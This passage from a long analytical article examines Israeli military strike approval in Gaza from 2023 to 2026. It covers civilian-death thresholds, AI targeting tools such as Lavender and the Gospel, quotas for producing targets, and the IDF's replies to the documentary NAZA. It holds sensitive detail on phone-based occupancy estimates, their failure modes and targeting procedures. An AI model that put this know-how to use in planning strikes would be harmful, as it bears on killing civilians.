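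The outcomes suggest that 20 civilian deaths was not a target that every strike had to meet. Kingsley reported that Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. This was almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere else, but still a small fraction of the thousands of targets the military struck. Airwars counted deaths, some of which may have been of militants, so its data cannot show how many civilian deaths planners had expected. The Cipher Brief also points out that casualty figures leave out strikes that commanders called off.

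### Did the number depend on the target?

The military's explanation works best if a threshold depends only on expected civilian deaths, such as when a colonel may approve up to 20 and a general must approve anything higher. Under such a rule, the approving officer judges what each target is worth. But several accounts describe limits that rose with the target's importance. +972's sources gave 15 or 20 deaths for a junior operative and as many as 100 for a commander, while the film's figures are 20 and 200. According to Ynet's summary of the New York Times investigation, the later reduction applied to "low-priority strikes".

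The Jerusalem Post article *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, which is sympathetic to the military, also refers to a "formula" for how many civilian deaths per Hamas official are acceptable collateral damage. The newspaper says the formula was never meant to produce automatic approval.

Proportionality requires comparing civilian deaths with military value, and a limit that rises with the target's rank reflects such a comparison. Whoever chose 20 for a foot soldier and a higher number for a battalion commander had made part of that judgement in advance, for every strike in the category. An officer could still refuse a particular strike, but he would know that his superiors had considered 20 civilian deaths acceptable to kill a foot soldier. Schmitt's worry about the daily cap also applies to these limits.

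The military's latest denial does not rule out a threshold of 20. Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in October 2026 that the IDF said it had never had an approval threshold of 200 and that the real ones were "much lower". It did not specify them. Fabian quoted the IDF as denying that its directives ever gave "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. Twenty is much lower than 200, and the order could have set it as an approval level, so the IDF has disputed the meaning of the figure of 20 more clearly than the figure itself.

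### The claim that one strike had approval for 500 deaths

The largest figure comes from an interviewee in *NAZA*. According to NPR's review, the film says the military approved 500 expected civilian deaths for a single high-value target. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the military called this "completely false" in September 2026 and said that there was no evidence for it and that nobody could independently verify the speaker's role. A military source then told JNS that the IDF had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number".

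This denial is much broader than the one about 100 deaths. It covers plans and approvals as well as completed strikes, and it makes no exception for several commanders meeting in one place. The claim rests on one anonymous man's loosely worded memory, with no date or target. *The airstrikes we canceled*, an essay on The Times of Israel's blogs by a reservist who defends the process, translates his original Hebrew as saying there was an approval of "like, 500 for a single person". The daily cap of 8 October was also 500, so he may have confused the two, although "for a single person" makes that less likely.

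A strike could have been approved but never carried out, leaving no casualty record to confirm the approval. The Guardian says it checked the film's testimony against classified documents, but has not said whether any of them concerned this approval. One public document would be enough to prove the claim, but for now the evidence for 500 is far weaker than the evidence for 20 or roughly 100.

### How planners estimated who was inside

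A limit of 20 civilian deaths can protect people only if the military knows roughly how many are in the building. In earlier operations, according to Ynet, the military used detailed intelligence about specific buildings. After 7 October it often relied on a simpler statistical model, based mainly on phone activity across a wide area. The military sometimes bombed a target only a few hours after identifying it.

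In its simplest form, such a model multiplies the number of people who lived in a building before the war by the share of the neighbourhood's population that still seems to be there. If 80 people lived in a building and a quarter of the neighbourhood's population remains, the estimate is 20. An officer with a limit of 20 could therefore approve a strike on the building, even assuming it would kill everyone inside.

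A correct count for the neighbourhood can still give planners the wrong number for every building in it. Suppose ten such buildings each housed 40 people, and 100 of the 400 residents have stayed. The model puts ten people in each building. If 50 people have gathered in each of the two buildings with basements, the other eight are empty. An officer who approves a strike on one of the two expects ten deaths and may cause 50. If he had known the real number, he would have had to send the decision to his superior.

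TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster, described an even cruder test in its summary of the Washington Post's investigation. When the military was considering bombing 50 buildings in northern Gaza, its software counted the active mobile phones there and compared that number with the estimated population. If less than 25 per cent of the population seemed to be present, the bombing could go ahead. Soldiers told the newspaper that the count missed children without phones, phones that were switched off and places with a poor signal.

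Those omissions could be large enough to make a full neighbourhood look empty. If none of an area's 1,000 residents has left, but 500 have no phone and the phones of another 260 have no power or signal, the software counts 240 phones, or 24 per cent of the population. The area passes the test although everyone is still at home. This is the worst case, and developers could correct for it by estimating how many people each active phone represents, but according to the soldiers, they had not. The error grows as electricity runs out and networks fail. TRT World connects the test to one operation, so the military may not have used it throughout Gaza.

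*The airstrikes we canceled*, an essay by a reservist, gives a more favourable account. It says intelligence teams constantly compared the population of each neighbourhood, street and block with its pre-war level, using phone signals, aerial images and whether people had followed evacuation calls. A neighbourhood on the front line might hold under 5 per cent of its pre-war population, while al-Mawasi, the humanitarian zone in the south, at times held around 300 per cent. The reservist accepts that the figures were never exact but denies that they were guesses.

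The two descriptions may fit different months. The IDF said its methods were generally very accurate and that it added surveillance and careful timing when it could. It also accepted that in "certain phases of the conflict" officers lacked the time or resources for some ways of assessing casualties. It argued that this was lawful because commanders must use the information reasonably available to them. The most likely such phase is the opening weeks, when the military was attacking hundreds of targets a day and mid-ranking officers first had the limit of 20.

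So whoever adopted the phone-based model also had some influence over the threshold. A model that consistently estimated half the true number of people inside a building would have had the same effect as doubling the limit, without anyone issuing a new order. The published accounts attribute the model to the military as a whole.

### The officers who defend the process

Several people who took part in such decisions say critics have the purpose of the estimate backwards. JNS's *What NAZA really means before the order to strike* is an essay by a former officer of the Israeli military body that coordinates civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories. The officer describes discussions in which everyone agreed that a target was lawful, but the strike had to wait because too many civilians were nearby. At other times, the officer writes, planners changed the weapon or direction of attack.

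The officer's essay is good evidence of what weighing a strike can involve, but the operations the officer names are those of 2008–09, 2012 and 2014, all before the order that raised the limit, and the officer had not seen the film. The essay also fits the New York Times's finding that the military was more careful in those wars. Ynet recounts that in 2014 the military warned neighbours by phone and fired a warning munition before destroying the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 the military gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, killing him and 20 members of his extended family. The IDF says that the law does not require a warning when giving one would allow a militant to escape.

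*The airstrikes we canceled* is more relevant testimony. It is by a reservist who has served since October 2023, including in the Air Force's planning and operations directorate, and whose job was partly to request strikes in support of ground troops. Planners usually expected those strikes to kill no civilians, and in rare cases a single-digit number. Superiors still refused some requests because the military need did not justify the risk.

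Those refusals are the best evidence for the military's reading of its thresholds. If officers turned down strikes with estimates below ten, they were not treating 20 as automatic permission. But a mortar position near advancing troops is a different kind of target from a militant at home with his family, and the reservist acknowledges that the military applies different calculations to senior commanders. The essay also doesn't date the refusals. Ground support in Gaza became a major task only after the invasion began in late October 2023, so the refusals may be weak evidence about the first three weeks of the war.

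The essay also quotes a reserve colonel, A., who commanded the Ramat David airbase until about 2025. He said he had planned and carried out thousands of strikes and had never seen an estimate near 500. He recalled a crew that waited two minutes because the conditions for a strike were wrong. During that time, the launcher they had come to destroy fired a salvo at Israel. His experience makes it less likely that such large estimates were common, but it does not rule out a single approval for one high-value target, which the Chief of Staff might have handled with a small group of planners.

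These officers describe real restraint, but the testimony against the military can be true even if some strikes were careful. The same army could cancel an attack on a lookout post because of three civilians and, in the same week, approve one on a fighter's home despite an estimate of 15 civilian deaths. The military's defenders do not describe any mid-ranking officer in October 2023 considering a strike on a junior militant's home and refusing it.

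### How much did the high command decide?

The high command set the limits. It issued the orders of 7 and 8 October, and the IDF confirmed to the New York Times that it had changed the rules for approving strikes. Ynet reports that the military tightened the rules from November 2023, amid international outrage, and halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in low-priority strikes. If the earlier limit was 20, the new one was ten, still twice what officers had sometimes accepted before the war.

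The tighter limit did not prevent large strikes on important targets. On 13 July 2024 the military attacked a compound in al-Mawasi to kill Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing. Airwars put the number of civilians reported killed at between 55 and 150.

The mid-ranking officers decided how to use the limits. The law required them to judge each strike, even one below the threshold, and the order left them free to refuse it. An officer who approved a strike that risked 18 civilian deaths because the number was below 20 was responsible for failing to make that judgement. But his superiors had raised the limit, widened the range of targets and removed the daily cap within four days, when they wanted thousands of strikes quickly. They could hardly have expected officers to examine each strike as a general had done when there were far fewer.

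The role of political leaders in October 2023 is less clear. Accounts of the two orders attribute them to the military and mention no minister. The reservist wrote that officers sometimes seek the defence minister's approval for strikes with very high estimates, but gave no example. By August 2026 politicians were more visibly involved. The Jerusalem Post, citing Army Radio, reported that strikes in Gaza now needed approval from Eyal Zamir, the Chief of Staff, whereas a division commander's approval had previously been enough. The IDF Spokesperson's Unit said that any escalation of the attack policy was a decision for the political leadership. Ynet's *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'* reported that the change effectively required political approval in some cases.

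Requiring higher-level approval works only if soldiers follow the rule. According to Ynet's *IDF probe finds troops acted without authorization in Gaza hospital strike*, Zamir said forces may attack hospitals only with high command approval or after extensive precautions. The military's inquiry found that the troops who struck Nasser Hospital in Khan Younis had acted without authorisation.

The 2026 rule shows how closely the leadership could control strikes when it wanted to. Ynet's *New Gaza restrictions* reports that Zamir personally approved the first strike under the rule, which killed the commander of a Hamas cell in Beit Lahia. Under the order of 7 October 2023, a mid-ranking officer could have approved an attack on the same man that risked killing up to 20 civilians.

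## Who set the number of targets to be produced?

The order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on thousands of sites, but the intelligence staff first had to find them. In earlier Gaza wars, the staff had found targets more slowly than the Air Force bombed them. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the Air Force, striking 100 to 200 targets a day, had nothing of military value left to bomb after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021.

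Hamas still had fighters, tunnels and rockets at those points, but Israel no longer knew where to find them. An air force in that position can stop bombing, hit the same places again or accept less valuable targets. The military set up the Target Administration Division in 2019 to avoid that choice. In effect, the division had to produce targets as fast as the air force could strike them, and that rate depends on planes, crews and bombs rather than on how many targets in Gaza are worth striking.

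The magazine collected the number of targets struck in each war. The last column divides its totals by the number of days.

| War | Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 days | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 days | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 days | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| May 2021 | 11 days | 1,500 | 136 |
| From 7 October 2023 | First 35 days | 15,000 | 429 |

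### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

The best-known figure for the division's output comes from a 2023 Ynet interview with Aviv Kochavi, the former Chief of Staff, which +972 quoted. He said that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the May 2021 war "this machine" generated 100 new ones every day. He was describing the division and its AI as a whole and did not name the Gospel in the passage quoted, though writers often attribute the figure to it. The Gospel probably contributed, since the IDF dates its first operational use to 2021, but its share of the 100 is unknown.

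Kochavi's comparison makes the improvement look larger than it was. The military struck at least 5,266 targets in the 2014 war, and preparing them at 50 a year would have taken more than a century. Most must have come from more productive years or from discoveries during the fighting. He was also comparing slow periods with a war, when surveillance is most intense and commanders are waiting for results.

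In 2021 the Air Force could run out of targets even with the new machine working, because it struck about 136 a day while the division produced 100. The stock therefore shrank even if every new target was fit to strike. By 2023 the military was generating targets faster than it attacked them for the first time, a senior officer in charge of the target bank told The Jerusalem Post. After the war began, the Air Force struck more than four times as many targets a day as the machine had produced in 2021, and it soon used up much of the existing bank.

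The IDF officially counted 2,687 targets in the first five days of the new war, over 12,000 by early November and 15,000 by 10 November. The first and last figures are for targets struck, and the 12,000 probably is too, since it fits the same pace. None of these totals measures how many targets the Gospel had suggested, and none is comparable with Lavender's 37,000, which counted people.

A suggestion becomes a target only when an officer approves it, and many approved targets may never be struck. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* accuses the film of treating intelligence assessments as final strike decisions. Multiplying Lavender's 37,000 names by the reported limit of 20 civilians makes the same mistake and gives 740,000 deaths, almost a third of Gaza's population and far more than the number killed. The number of suggestions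 that analysts and commanders rejected would be much more useful because it would show whether their review made any difference, but the official totals do not include it.

### The book by "Brigadier General Y.S."

The book *The Human-Machine Team* appeared in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." Five sources in Unit 8200 confirmed to +972 that the author was Yossi Sariel, the unit's commander at the time. Haaretz also reported that he was the author.

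Sariel proposed a machine to overcome the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. It would combine images, phone data, social media connections, battlefield information, contacts and photographs. He wrote that it could help a military create tens of thousands of targets, while people alone "cannot produce enough targets per day".

The argument depends heavily on what "enough" means. Enough targets to defeat an enemy may be far fewer than enough to keep an air force busy. Generating targets faster also worsens the bottleneck in examining them. Suppose software suggests 1,000 targets a day and the available officers can examine 50 properly. Their commander can find more officers, leave 950 suggestions unexamined or tell the officers to work faster. Sariel wanted a human to make the final decision, but that does not settle which of these options the commander should choose.

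Sariel headed the unit that developed Lavender, and his book is good evidence that two years before the war he considered a shortage of targets the main problem. The book set no number of targets for Gaza, and nobody was obliged to follow it.

### "Why not 5,000?"

The most senior person reported to have demanded a number is Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (Anzalone, 2025) summarised a report by the Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea in Ynet. At a meeting on 9 October 2023, Herzi Halevi, the Chief of Staff, reportedly said that the military was bombing 1,500 targets a day. Netanyahu banged on the table and asked, "Why not 5,000?" When told that the military lacked the intelligence for so many strikes, he replied that he was not interested in targets and that the military should take down houses.

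Barnea's sources are anonymous, and Anzalone's summary, published almost a year and a half after the meeting, includes no response from Netanyahu or Halevi. The account also favors the army, because it shows Halevi asking for intelligence while Netanyahu demands destruction. A record of the meeting could settle the matter. Israel National News' *Secret transcripts expose Netanyahu's clashes with top brass* (2026) reported that newly revealed war-cabinet transcripts showed fierce disagreements over Gaza, so at least some wartime discussions were recorded in writing.

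The figure of 1,500 targets a day is almost certainly wrong. At that rate, the military would have struck 4,500 targets by the end of 9 October, but it counted 2,687 in the first five days. At the average pace of those five days, it would have struck about 1,600 in three days, so Halevi may have been giving a running total that somebody later remembered as a daily rate. If so, Netanyahu may have been asking why the total was not three times as high. If he did mean 5,000 a day, he wanted the military to strike almost as many targets every day as it had in the whole 2014 war.

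He got neither. After the first five days, the average fell from 537 targets a day to about 410. He was also reportedly telling the army to bomb without targets, which was not really a request for the Target Administration Division to work faster.

The exchange may still have influenced the military. The high command removed the daily cap of 500 expected civilian deaths on 10 October, the day after the meeting. But commanders had their own reasons to drop a rule that was slowing them down, and the exchange cannot explain the orders of 7 and 8 October, which came before it.

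Senior officers were also publicly calling for large-scale bombing. On the day of the meeting, the IDF's spokesperson, Daniel Hagari, said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". The Air Force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, told reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target, but that the Air Force had hit whole neighbourhoods without surgical precision. Netanyahu may have wanted more targets than the generals could deliver, but they favoured heavy bombing without being told to.

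### The pressure in the target rooms

Officers further down the chain of command describe pressure to produce targets but seldom say where it originated. B., the senior officer who used Lavender, told +972 that superiors constantly pressed his target room to "Bring us more targets" and "really shouted at us". A source who had worked in the Target Administration Division described working from a checklist, without time to look at any target deeply, and said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". +972 published this account in November 2023 without saying when the source had served, so it may describe the division before the war.

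These witnesses all spoke to Abraham's outlets, and The Times of Israel reports that the military has dismissed some of his work as lacking "fundamental military understanding". But outside those outlets, five sources also told The New York Times that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. Of all these accounts, theirs comes closest to describing a quota.

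A Ynetnews report that also appears to confirm this is weaker evidence, because it probably quotes A., the same officer who spoke to +972. The officer in the report said that superiors were always pressing for more targets because Israel had to dismantle Hamas at any cost. Those words closely resemble A.'s testimony to +972, and Ynetnews was summarising the Guardian, which had used the magazine's testimony.

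Some of the pressure to produce targets came from colleagues. B. recalled that people around him were frustrated that Israel was not attacking enough, though he saw that another thousand Gazans had died by the end of the day. D., whom the army called up immediately after 7 October, described "hysteria in the professional ranks" and said the only thing they knew to do was start bombing. Officers in that state would have looked for more targets even if their superiors had not set a number.

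The officer who added about 1,200 names to a tracking system is the clearest example of someone acting on the pressure without an order. He told the magazine that staff put more people into Where's Daddy? and similar software whenever the pace of assassinations slowed. He said that adding the names made sense to him at the time, but that it seemed a serious decision in retrospect.

Anzalone cites the officer's words as an example of sources changing Lavender's inputs to get more names. The original article does not support this, since the officer only chose whom to track. Another source described the usual method as "broad hunting", in which staff copied names from lists the target system produced and waited to see whom they could kill. An officer can add 1,200 people in a day this way because he does not have to build a case against any of them.

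The officer is the only source for his decision, and he did not say how many of the 1,200 died. No superior seems to have asked him for that number. But somebody had given him the access to act without permission, and he had learned that a fall in attacks was a problem he should fix.

### How a demand for numbers changes the other settings

This example, with invented figures, shows why an officer might need another 1,200 names. Officers in a target room track 3,000 people. On an average day, one in ten comes home and sets off an alert, and half of those homes have few enough civilians inside for a strike to fall within the civilian-harm threshold. The officers can therefore offer their commanders 150 strikes a day. A few weeks later, 1,200 of the people they track have died, fled or lost their phones, and the officers can offer only 90. The commanders ask why the number has fallen.

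Adding 1,200 people brings the number back to 150. If the room's staff are already tracking everyone above the cut-off score, the additional people must come from below it and will include a larger share who are not militants. The commanders have asked for 150 strikes without specifying a score. The lower cut-off matches B.'s account that his unit attacked at a lower threshold on days without targets.

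They could also reach 150 without adding names if the civilian-harm threshold rose until five-sixths of the homes fell within it. B.'s testimony suggests that this threshold also affected output. He said the permitted number of civilian deaths for each junior militant was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, "which made it really difficult for us to attack", because a family at home put the house off limits. Then "they raised the number again". He did not say who raised it or that a shortage of strikes was the reason. The New York Times found that the limit was first tightened in November, so B. may have been describing a rule in his own part of the army.

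Staff could also spend less time locating each target. A source told +972 that the military sometimes bombed using a broad estimate of a phone's position, killing civilians, because a more accurate estimate would have taken a little more work.

Another of the magazine's sources, C., seems to contradict the idea of a shortage. He said that the targets never ended and that if one attack did not go ahead, there were "another 36,000 waiting", whereas B. said that his unit got through its targets very quickly. They were probably counting different things. C.'s figure is close to the total number of people Lavender marked at its peak, while B. needed people with high enough scores whom his unit could find that day.

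Review time can fall in much the same way. Suppose a quarter of the software's recommendations are wrong. One analyst spends 40 minutes on each file and catches every mistake. In eight hours he reads 12 files, rejects three and delivers nine targets. His colleague spends five minutes on each file and catches one mistake in five. In the same eight hours he reads 96 files, rejects five and delivers 91 targets, 19 of which are wrong.

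A commander who sees only the totals will think the second analyst is ten times as productive. The first analyst will soon realize what his superiors value, and he can deliver more targets only by reading faster or rejecting fewer recommendations. The written procedure still requires both men to examine every recommendation thoroughly, and the commander can truthfully say he never told anyone to skip a check.

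Judging analysts by the number of targets they produce would be less dangerous if errors were traced back to them, because a commander could then subtract the wrong targets from each analyst's total. But Noah Sylvia wrote for RUSI in 2024 that there was no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. If errors weren't reported back to the analysts either, the number of targets was the only measure of their work that changed from day to day.

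### The case for speed

The military had good reasons to want targets quickly. Israel Hayom (2024) described the order of 1 p.m. on 7 October as a direct response to that morning's killings and hostage-taking. Israel estimated that Hamas had roughly 30,000 members. The Air Force had run out of useful targets in two earlier wars, and Hamas had survived both. A commander in October 2023 could reasonably conclude that Israel had to hit Hamas much harder than before.

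Some targets also lose their value within hours. Senior Hamas officials go into tunnels when a war starts, and rocket crews move after they fire. Israeli soldiers were about to enter Gaza, and fighters at any anti-tank position the Air Force failed to find beforehand might kill them.

The need for speed is a reason to act quickly on a target once somebody has found it, but it does not explain the need for a particular number. If analysts can find 300 worthwhile targets today and their superiors demand 500, the other 200 will not be worthwhile. About half of the targets struck in the first five days were "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. The IDF said it was attacking Hamas's headquarters and other assets inside them. Even so, the argument from urgency is weak for these targets, because buildings cannot move or hide.

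The aim of freeing the hostages does not clearly justify the demand for large numbers of targets either. Heavy bombing might push Hamas towards a deal, but an analyst who barely examines a house is less likely to notice signs of a hostage inside. One of the magazine's sources suggested a less defensible motive, saying there was a feeling that senior officials knew they had failed on 7 October and wanted to give the public an image of victory. He was describing a mood among colleagues and offered no evidence of what the officials thought.

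The demand for targets eventually fell. Israel Hayom, summarising the New York Times investigation, reported that Israel fired about 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months combined. That means the daily rate dropped by at least about four-fifths. The first weeks may have been an emergency, after which the military slowed down.

The officers who spoke to +972 gave other reasons. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. His dates are hard to reconcile with those of other sources, who said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Others mentioned American pressure, and said that most homes were already damaged or destroyed and most people had left them. None of them said that the bombing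 stopped because Lavender had marked too many of the wrong people.

Ynet's *'The mission will be completed'* describes a later operation by the same intelligence directorate. Its small NILI unit hunts people who took part in the 7 October attack. A captain and an analyst spent about ten months on one man, Ahmed Shaer, who was among those who abducted Avinatan Or and Noa Argamani. They had to connect him to the kidnapping, narrow his location to several buildings and then identify the room where he slept. On the night of the strike, they had two minutes to brief the Air Force, Southern Command and the Shin Bet security service.

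Ten months of work on every name would have been too much to expect in October 2023, but analysts could have spent far longer than a few seconds on each. Sylvia pointed out that machine learning could in theory have helped them judge targets much more accurately, by combining intelligence into a fuller picture of each one.

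## What has the Israeli military said about who decides?

Since April 2024 the Israeli military has consistently said that people, not software, decide whom and what to strike. Its account of the software's role has changed more. In November 2023 it presented the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly, but within five months it was saying that its tools help analysts find relevant information.

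### From target factory to database

The earliest statement was a page on the IDF's website about its target factory. In an English translation quoted by The Washington Times, the IDF wrote that the Gospel "allows the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The system arrived at a recommendation through "the rapid and automatic extraction of updated intelligence". The military was proud of this capability and had little reason to play down what the software did. The quoted passages give no error rate or review time.

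In an April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF wrote that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts use such tools and that its directives require them to verify targets independently. It denied that the database is a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

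The IDF did not dispute Lavender's existence when journalists asked, according to ANI's *Israel military using AI to bomb targets in Gaza*. *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (Schrader, 2024) reported that an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended its use on 7 April.

The IDF's description of Lavender as a database does not rule out scoring, because a database can hold a score beside each name. The IDF also said Lavender contains information on "military operatives" but denied that it lists only confirmed ones. Lavender must therefore include some people whom the military merely suspects. The IDF has not explained what gets a suspected person listed or how many people the database contains.

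The IDF's denial of prediction is much firmer, but it is hard to reconcile with a public lecture in February 2023, in which Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200 described a tool that learned from a list of known militants and ranked other people. The denial is in the present tense, so the IDF may have meant that it no longer used this tool. It may also have meant that only an analyst "identifies" anyone, and that a ranking is just a suggestion.

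A third possibility is that Yoav's tool predicted a man's role in a militant group rather than whether he belonged to one. Ynetnews reported him as saying that it picked out rocket-unit leaders from militants the military already knew about. But Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded from the same lecture that the algorithm scores people whom nobody has classified.

In the same reply, the IDF wrote that its legal practice and policy on who counts as a lawful target had not changed during the war. That leaves open whether other targeting rules changed. For example, the military could drop its pre-war restriction on killing junior operatives at home without changing its view that the law allowed attacks on any member of Hamas's armed wing.

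### The June 2024 explanation

The IDF published its fullest account of the two tools on 18 June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026, after the dispute over *NAZA*. The current wording is therefore the IDF's latest position and may differ from the original.

Most of the article describes a procedure in which an analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says its tools combine intelligence more efficiently than people could by hand, but it no longer mentions the pace of target production. It writes that the tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own". This could be consistent with the 2023 page if "produce" there covered the whole process, including the steps people carry out. But the IDF now presents the software as a way to improve each analysis, whereas the 2023 page presented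 it as a way to produce targets faster.

The IDF describes the Gospel in more detail than Lavender. It writes that the Gospel suggests physical objects with "greater potential of a military affiliation", and so accepts that the software rates some buildings as more promising than others. It also sets out how analysts must check these suggestions, but gives no such steps for Lavender. It says only that the Lavender database connects information about operatives, that this information is up to date and verified, and that a person's inclusion "cannot be solely relied upon" to identify him as a terrorist.

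The word "solely" allows a person's presence in Lavender to count as part of the evidence against him, and the IDF does not say how large a part. An analyst who relied on Lavender and one weak additional record would comply with that sentence, though he might still violate the requirement to examine the case independently.

The IDF also writes that neither tool generates new intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise access. This statement does not rule out that Lavender scores people, either. Such a score would be new in the sense that no analyst could look it up in an intercepted call or an informant's report, but someone with enough time could calculate it from the same records.

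At the start of the article, the IDF rejects as "completely false" the claims that AI selects targets autonomously and that the military uses the tools to strike unlawfully. The first denial does not address the account of B., +972's main witness on the review standard, who spent about 20 seconds on each name but never said that Lavender acted alone. SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024) quoted a source who said officers treated the output as if "it were a human decision". Officers could have done this while the procedure required a person at every stage.

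The article does not mention a cut-off score or who would set one, and it gives no minimum time for a review. The IDF claims its tools make analysis "less prone to errors" but gives no error rate with or without them. The article discusses only two programs. The Washington Post investigation that NZ Herald republished named others, including Alchemist, Depth of Wisdom, Hunter and Flow. The IDF does not mention Where's Daddy? or any of these.

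### What did the military say changed in October 2023?

The IDF's most informative statement about October 2023 is its January 2025 reply to the New York Times. It wrote that the Hamas attack had severely strained command and control, which "required an immediate adjustment of the relevant operational regulations". It said the changes allowed forces on the ground to respond, while some powers remained where they were, "without delegation down the chain of command". The IDF kept adjusting the rules after clearing Hamas fighters from Israeli territory.

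This confirms that the military moved some authority to lower ranks, but the IDF did not say who ordered the changes or which powers it kept at the top. It wrote that "IDF regulations may adjust the authority level" for approving attacks, but did not say who writes those regulations and therefore who set the civilian-harm threshold. It also did not say whether the rules for intelligence staff had changed in October 2023.

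In its January 2025 statement, the IDF also narrowed an earlier denial about commanders. In April 2024, a lieutenant colonel quoted by The Washington Times had written that no Hamas individual "was targeted with an expected 100 civilian casualties". In January, the IDF denied only that it had carried out attacks aimed solely at one commander and expected to endanger more than 100 people. The strike on Ibrahim Biari, which reportedly had an estimate of roughly 100 casualties, could contradict the April denial but not the January one.

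### The replies to *NAZA*

Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, wrote that the documentary's central claim was that the military routinely built mass civilian deaths into its targeting decisions. Much of the military's answer was about software, although the accusation is mainly against people.

On the day of the premiere, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported the film's claims alongside the military's April 2024 reply about Lavender. The next day, 11 September, the IDF spokesperson said in a new statement that strikes were selected and approved by "human personnel only", and questioned whether the anonymous speakers had served in the army. In the briefing that JNS reported later that month, a military source said AI does not determine whether a person or object becomes a target or whether the military strikes it.

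The IDF published its detailed response on 1 October, with ten pages in English and 17 in Hebrew. According to Fabian, the IDF wrote that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike in the IDF", and that Lavender is a database to assist analysts, not a database of approved targets. It said that "authorized intelligence officers" identify targets. In the June 2024 explanation, an analyst identifies the target and an authorised officer approves it. The October wording is probably shorthand for both steps, but the difference matters because a second person might catch the first one's mistake.

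i24NEWS reported another denial, that AI had autonomously generated tens of thousands of human targets whom the military then struck. This rejects several claims at once. Suppose Lavender marked 37,000 people, an officer accepted each name after 20 seconds, and the military struck only some of them. The denial would be true, because a person had accepted every name and the military had not struck them all, but it would say nothing about how many people the software marked or how closely anyone checked.

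In its October response, as quoted by Fabian, the IDF also accepted that the moral weight the interviewees described "is real" and said it expects soldiers to feel it. It argued that their distress reflects how seriously the military took such decisions, not indifference. That is a fair reading of some testimony, but not all of it. The National's *Naza review* (2026) quotes another interviewee as calling the work "so insanely fun" and describing an atmosphere in which nobody objected.

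If the IDF is right that no algorithm ever decided a strike, it cannot blame an algorithm for a wrongful one. The filmmakers' argument that officers calculated civilian deaths in advance and accepted them also depends on people having made the decisions. Noah Sylvia had already argued in his first commentary for RUSI that human operators knowingly approve every Israeli target, whether software or a person first suggested it.

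### Where do the statements contradict the testimony?

The table sets the main points of the testimony beside the official position.

| Question | Testimony | Official position | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Lavender predict who is a militant? | It rates people from 1 to 100 | The IDF uses no AI system that tries to predict this | Yes |
| Was a Lavender mark enough to make someone a target? | In some units, yes | It can never be the sole basis | Both could be true if units ignored the rule or read it loosely |
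| How long did a review last? | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | The analyst must examine the case independently, with no minimum time stated | Both could be true |
| How often was Lavender wrong? | 10 per cent of the time in a sample, or 15 per cent according to the film | The tools reduce errors, with no figure given | The IDF has not answered |
| Who set the cut-off score? | One officer said it fell on days without targets, but did not name who lowered it | No mention of a score | The IDF has not answered |
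| Did the rules change in October 2023? | Officers could check less and risk more civilians | The law stayed the same, but operational regulations changed | They agree that approval rules changed, but the IDF has not answered on intelligence checks |
| What did a limit of 20 civilian deaths mean? | Permission to strike | At most an approval level, with each strike still weighed | Yes, on its meaning |
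| Did anyone approve a strike expected to kill 500 civilians? | One interviewee recalled such an approval | Never | Yes |

The IDF and the witnesses directly contradict each other less than the angry tone of the dispute suggests. On whether a Lavender mark is enough to target someone and how long reviews take, the IDF has described its requirements for officers, while the witnesses have described what some officers did. The IDF could contradict B. directly by stating how long reviews took in units like his.

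The IDF's objection that it cannot investigate anonymous claims is reasonable when a claim describes a single strike without giving a date or location, but weaker when it describes a general practice. If the software recorded when analysts opened and closed each file, the military could calculate typical review times for late October 2023 without knowing who spoke to journalists. It could also look for the report on the sample of several hundred names, and either publish the error rate or say that no such test took place.

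### Cancelled strikes and the separation of roles

The best argument for the tools is that they could help analysts catch the error B. thought most common, in which a militant had given his phone to someone else. For example, one record might link a phone to a Hamas squad leader, while an informant reported that he gave it to his brother in August. An analyst who saw only the first record might mistake the brother for a militant. A database that showed both reports together could save the brother's life, as long as the analyst read both.

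Software can also help to protect bystanders. Matías Rott, a cyber-intelligence expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, gave the example of planners choosing the direction of an attack on a building so that the blast faces open ground instead of a neighbouring building. He was describing software that models a strike, not software that suggests whom to kill. The same article pointed out that +972's own sources had described checks for collateral damage before bombing, and attacks on suspected junior operatives that did not go ahead.

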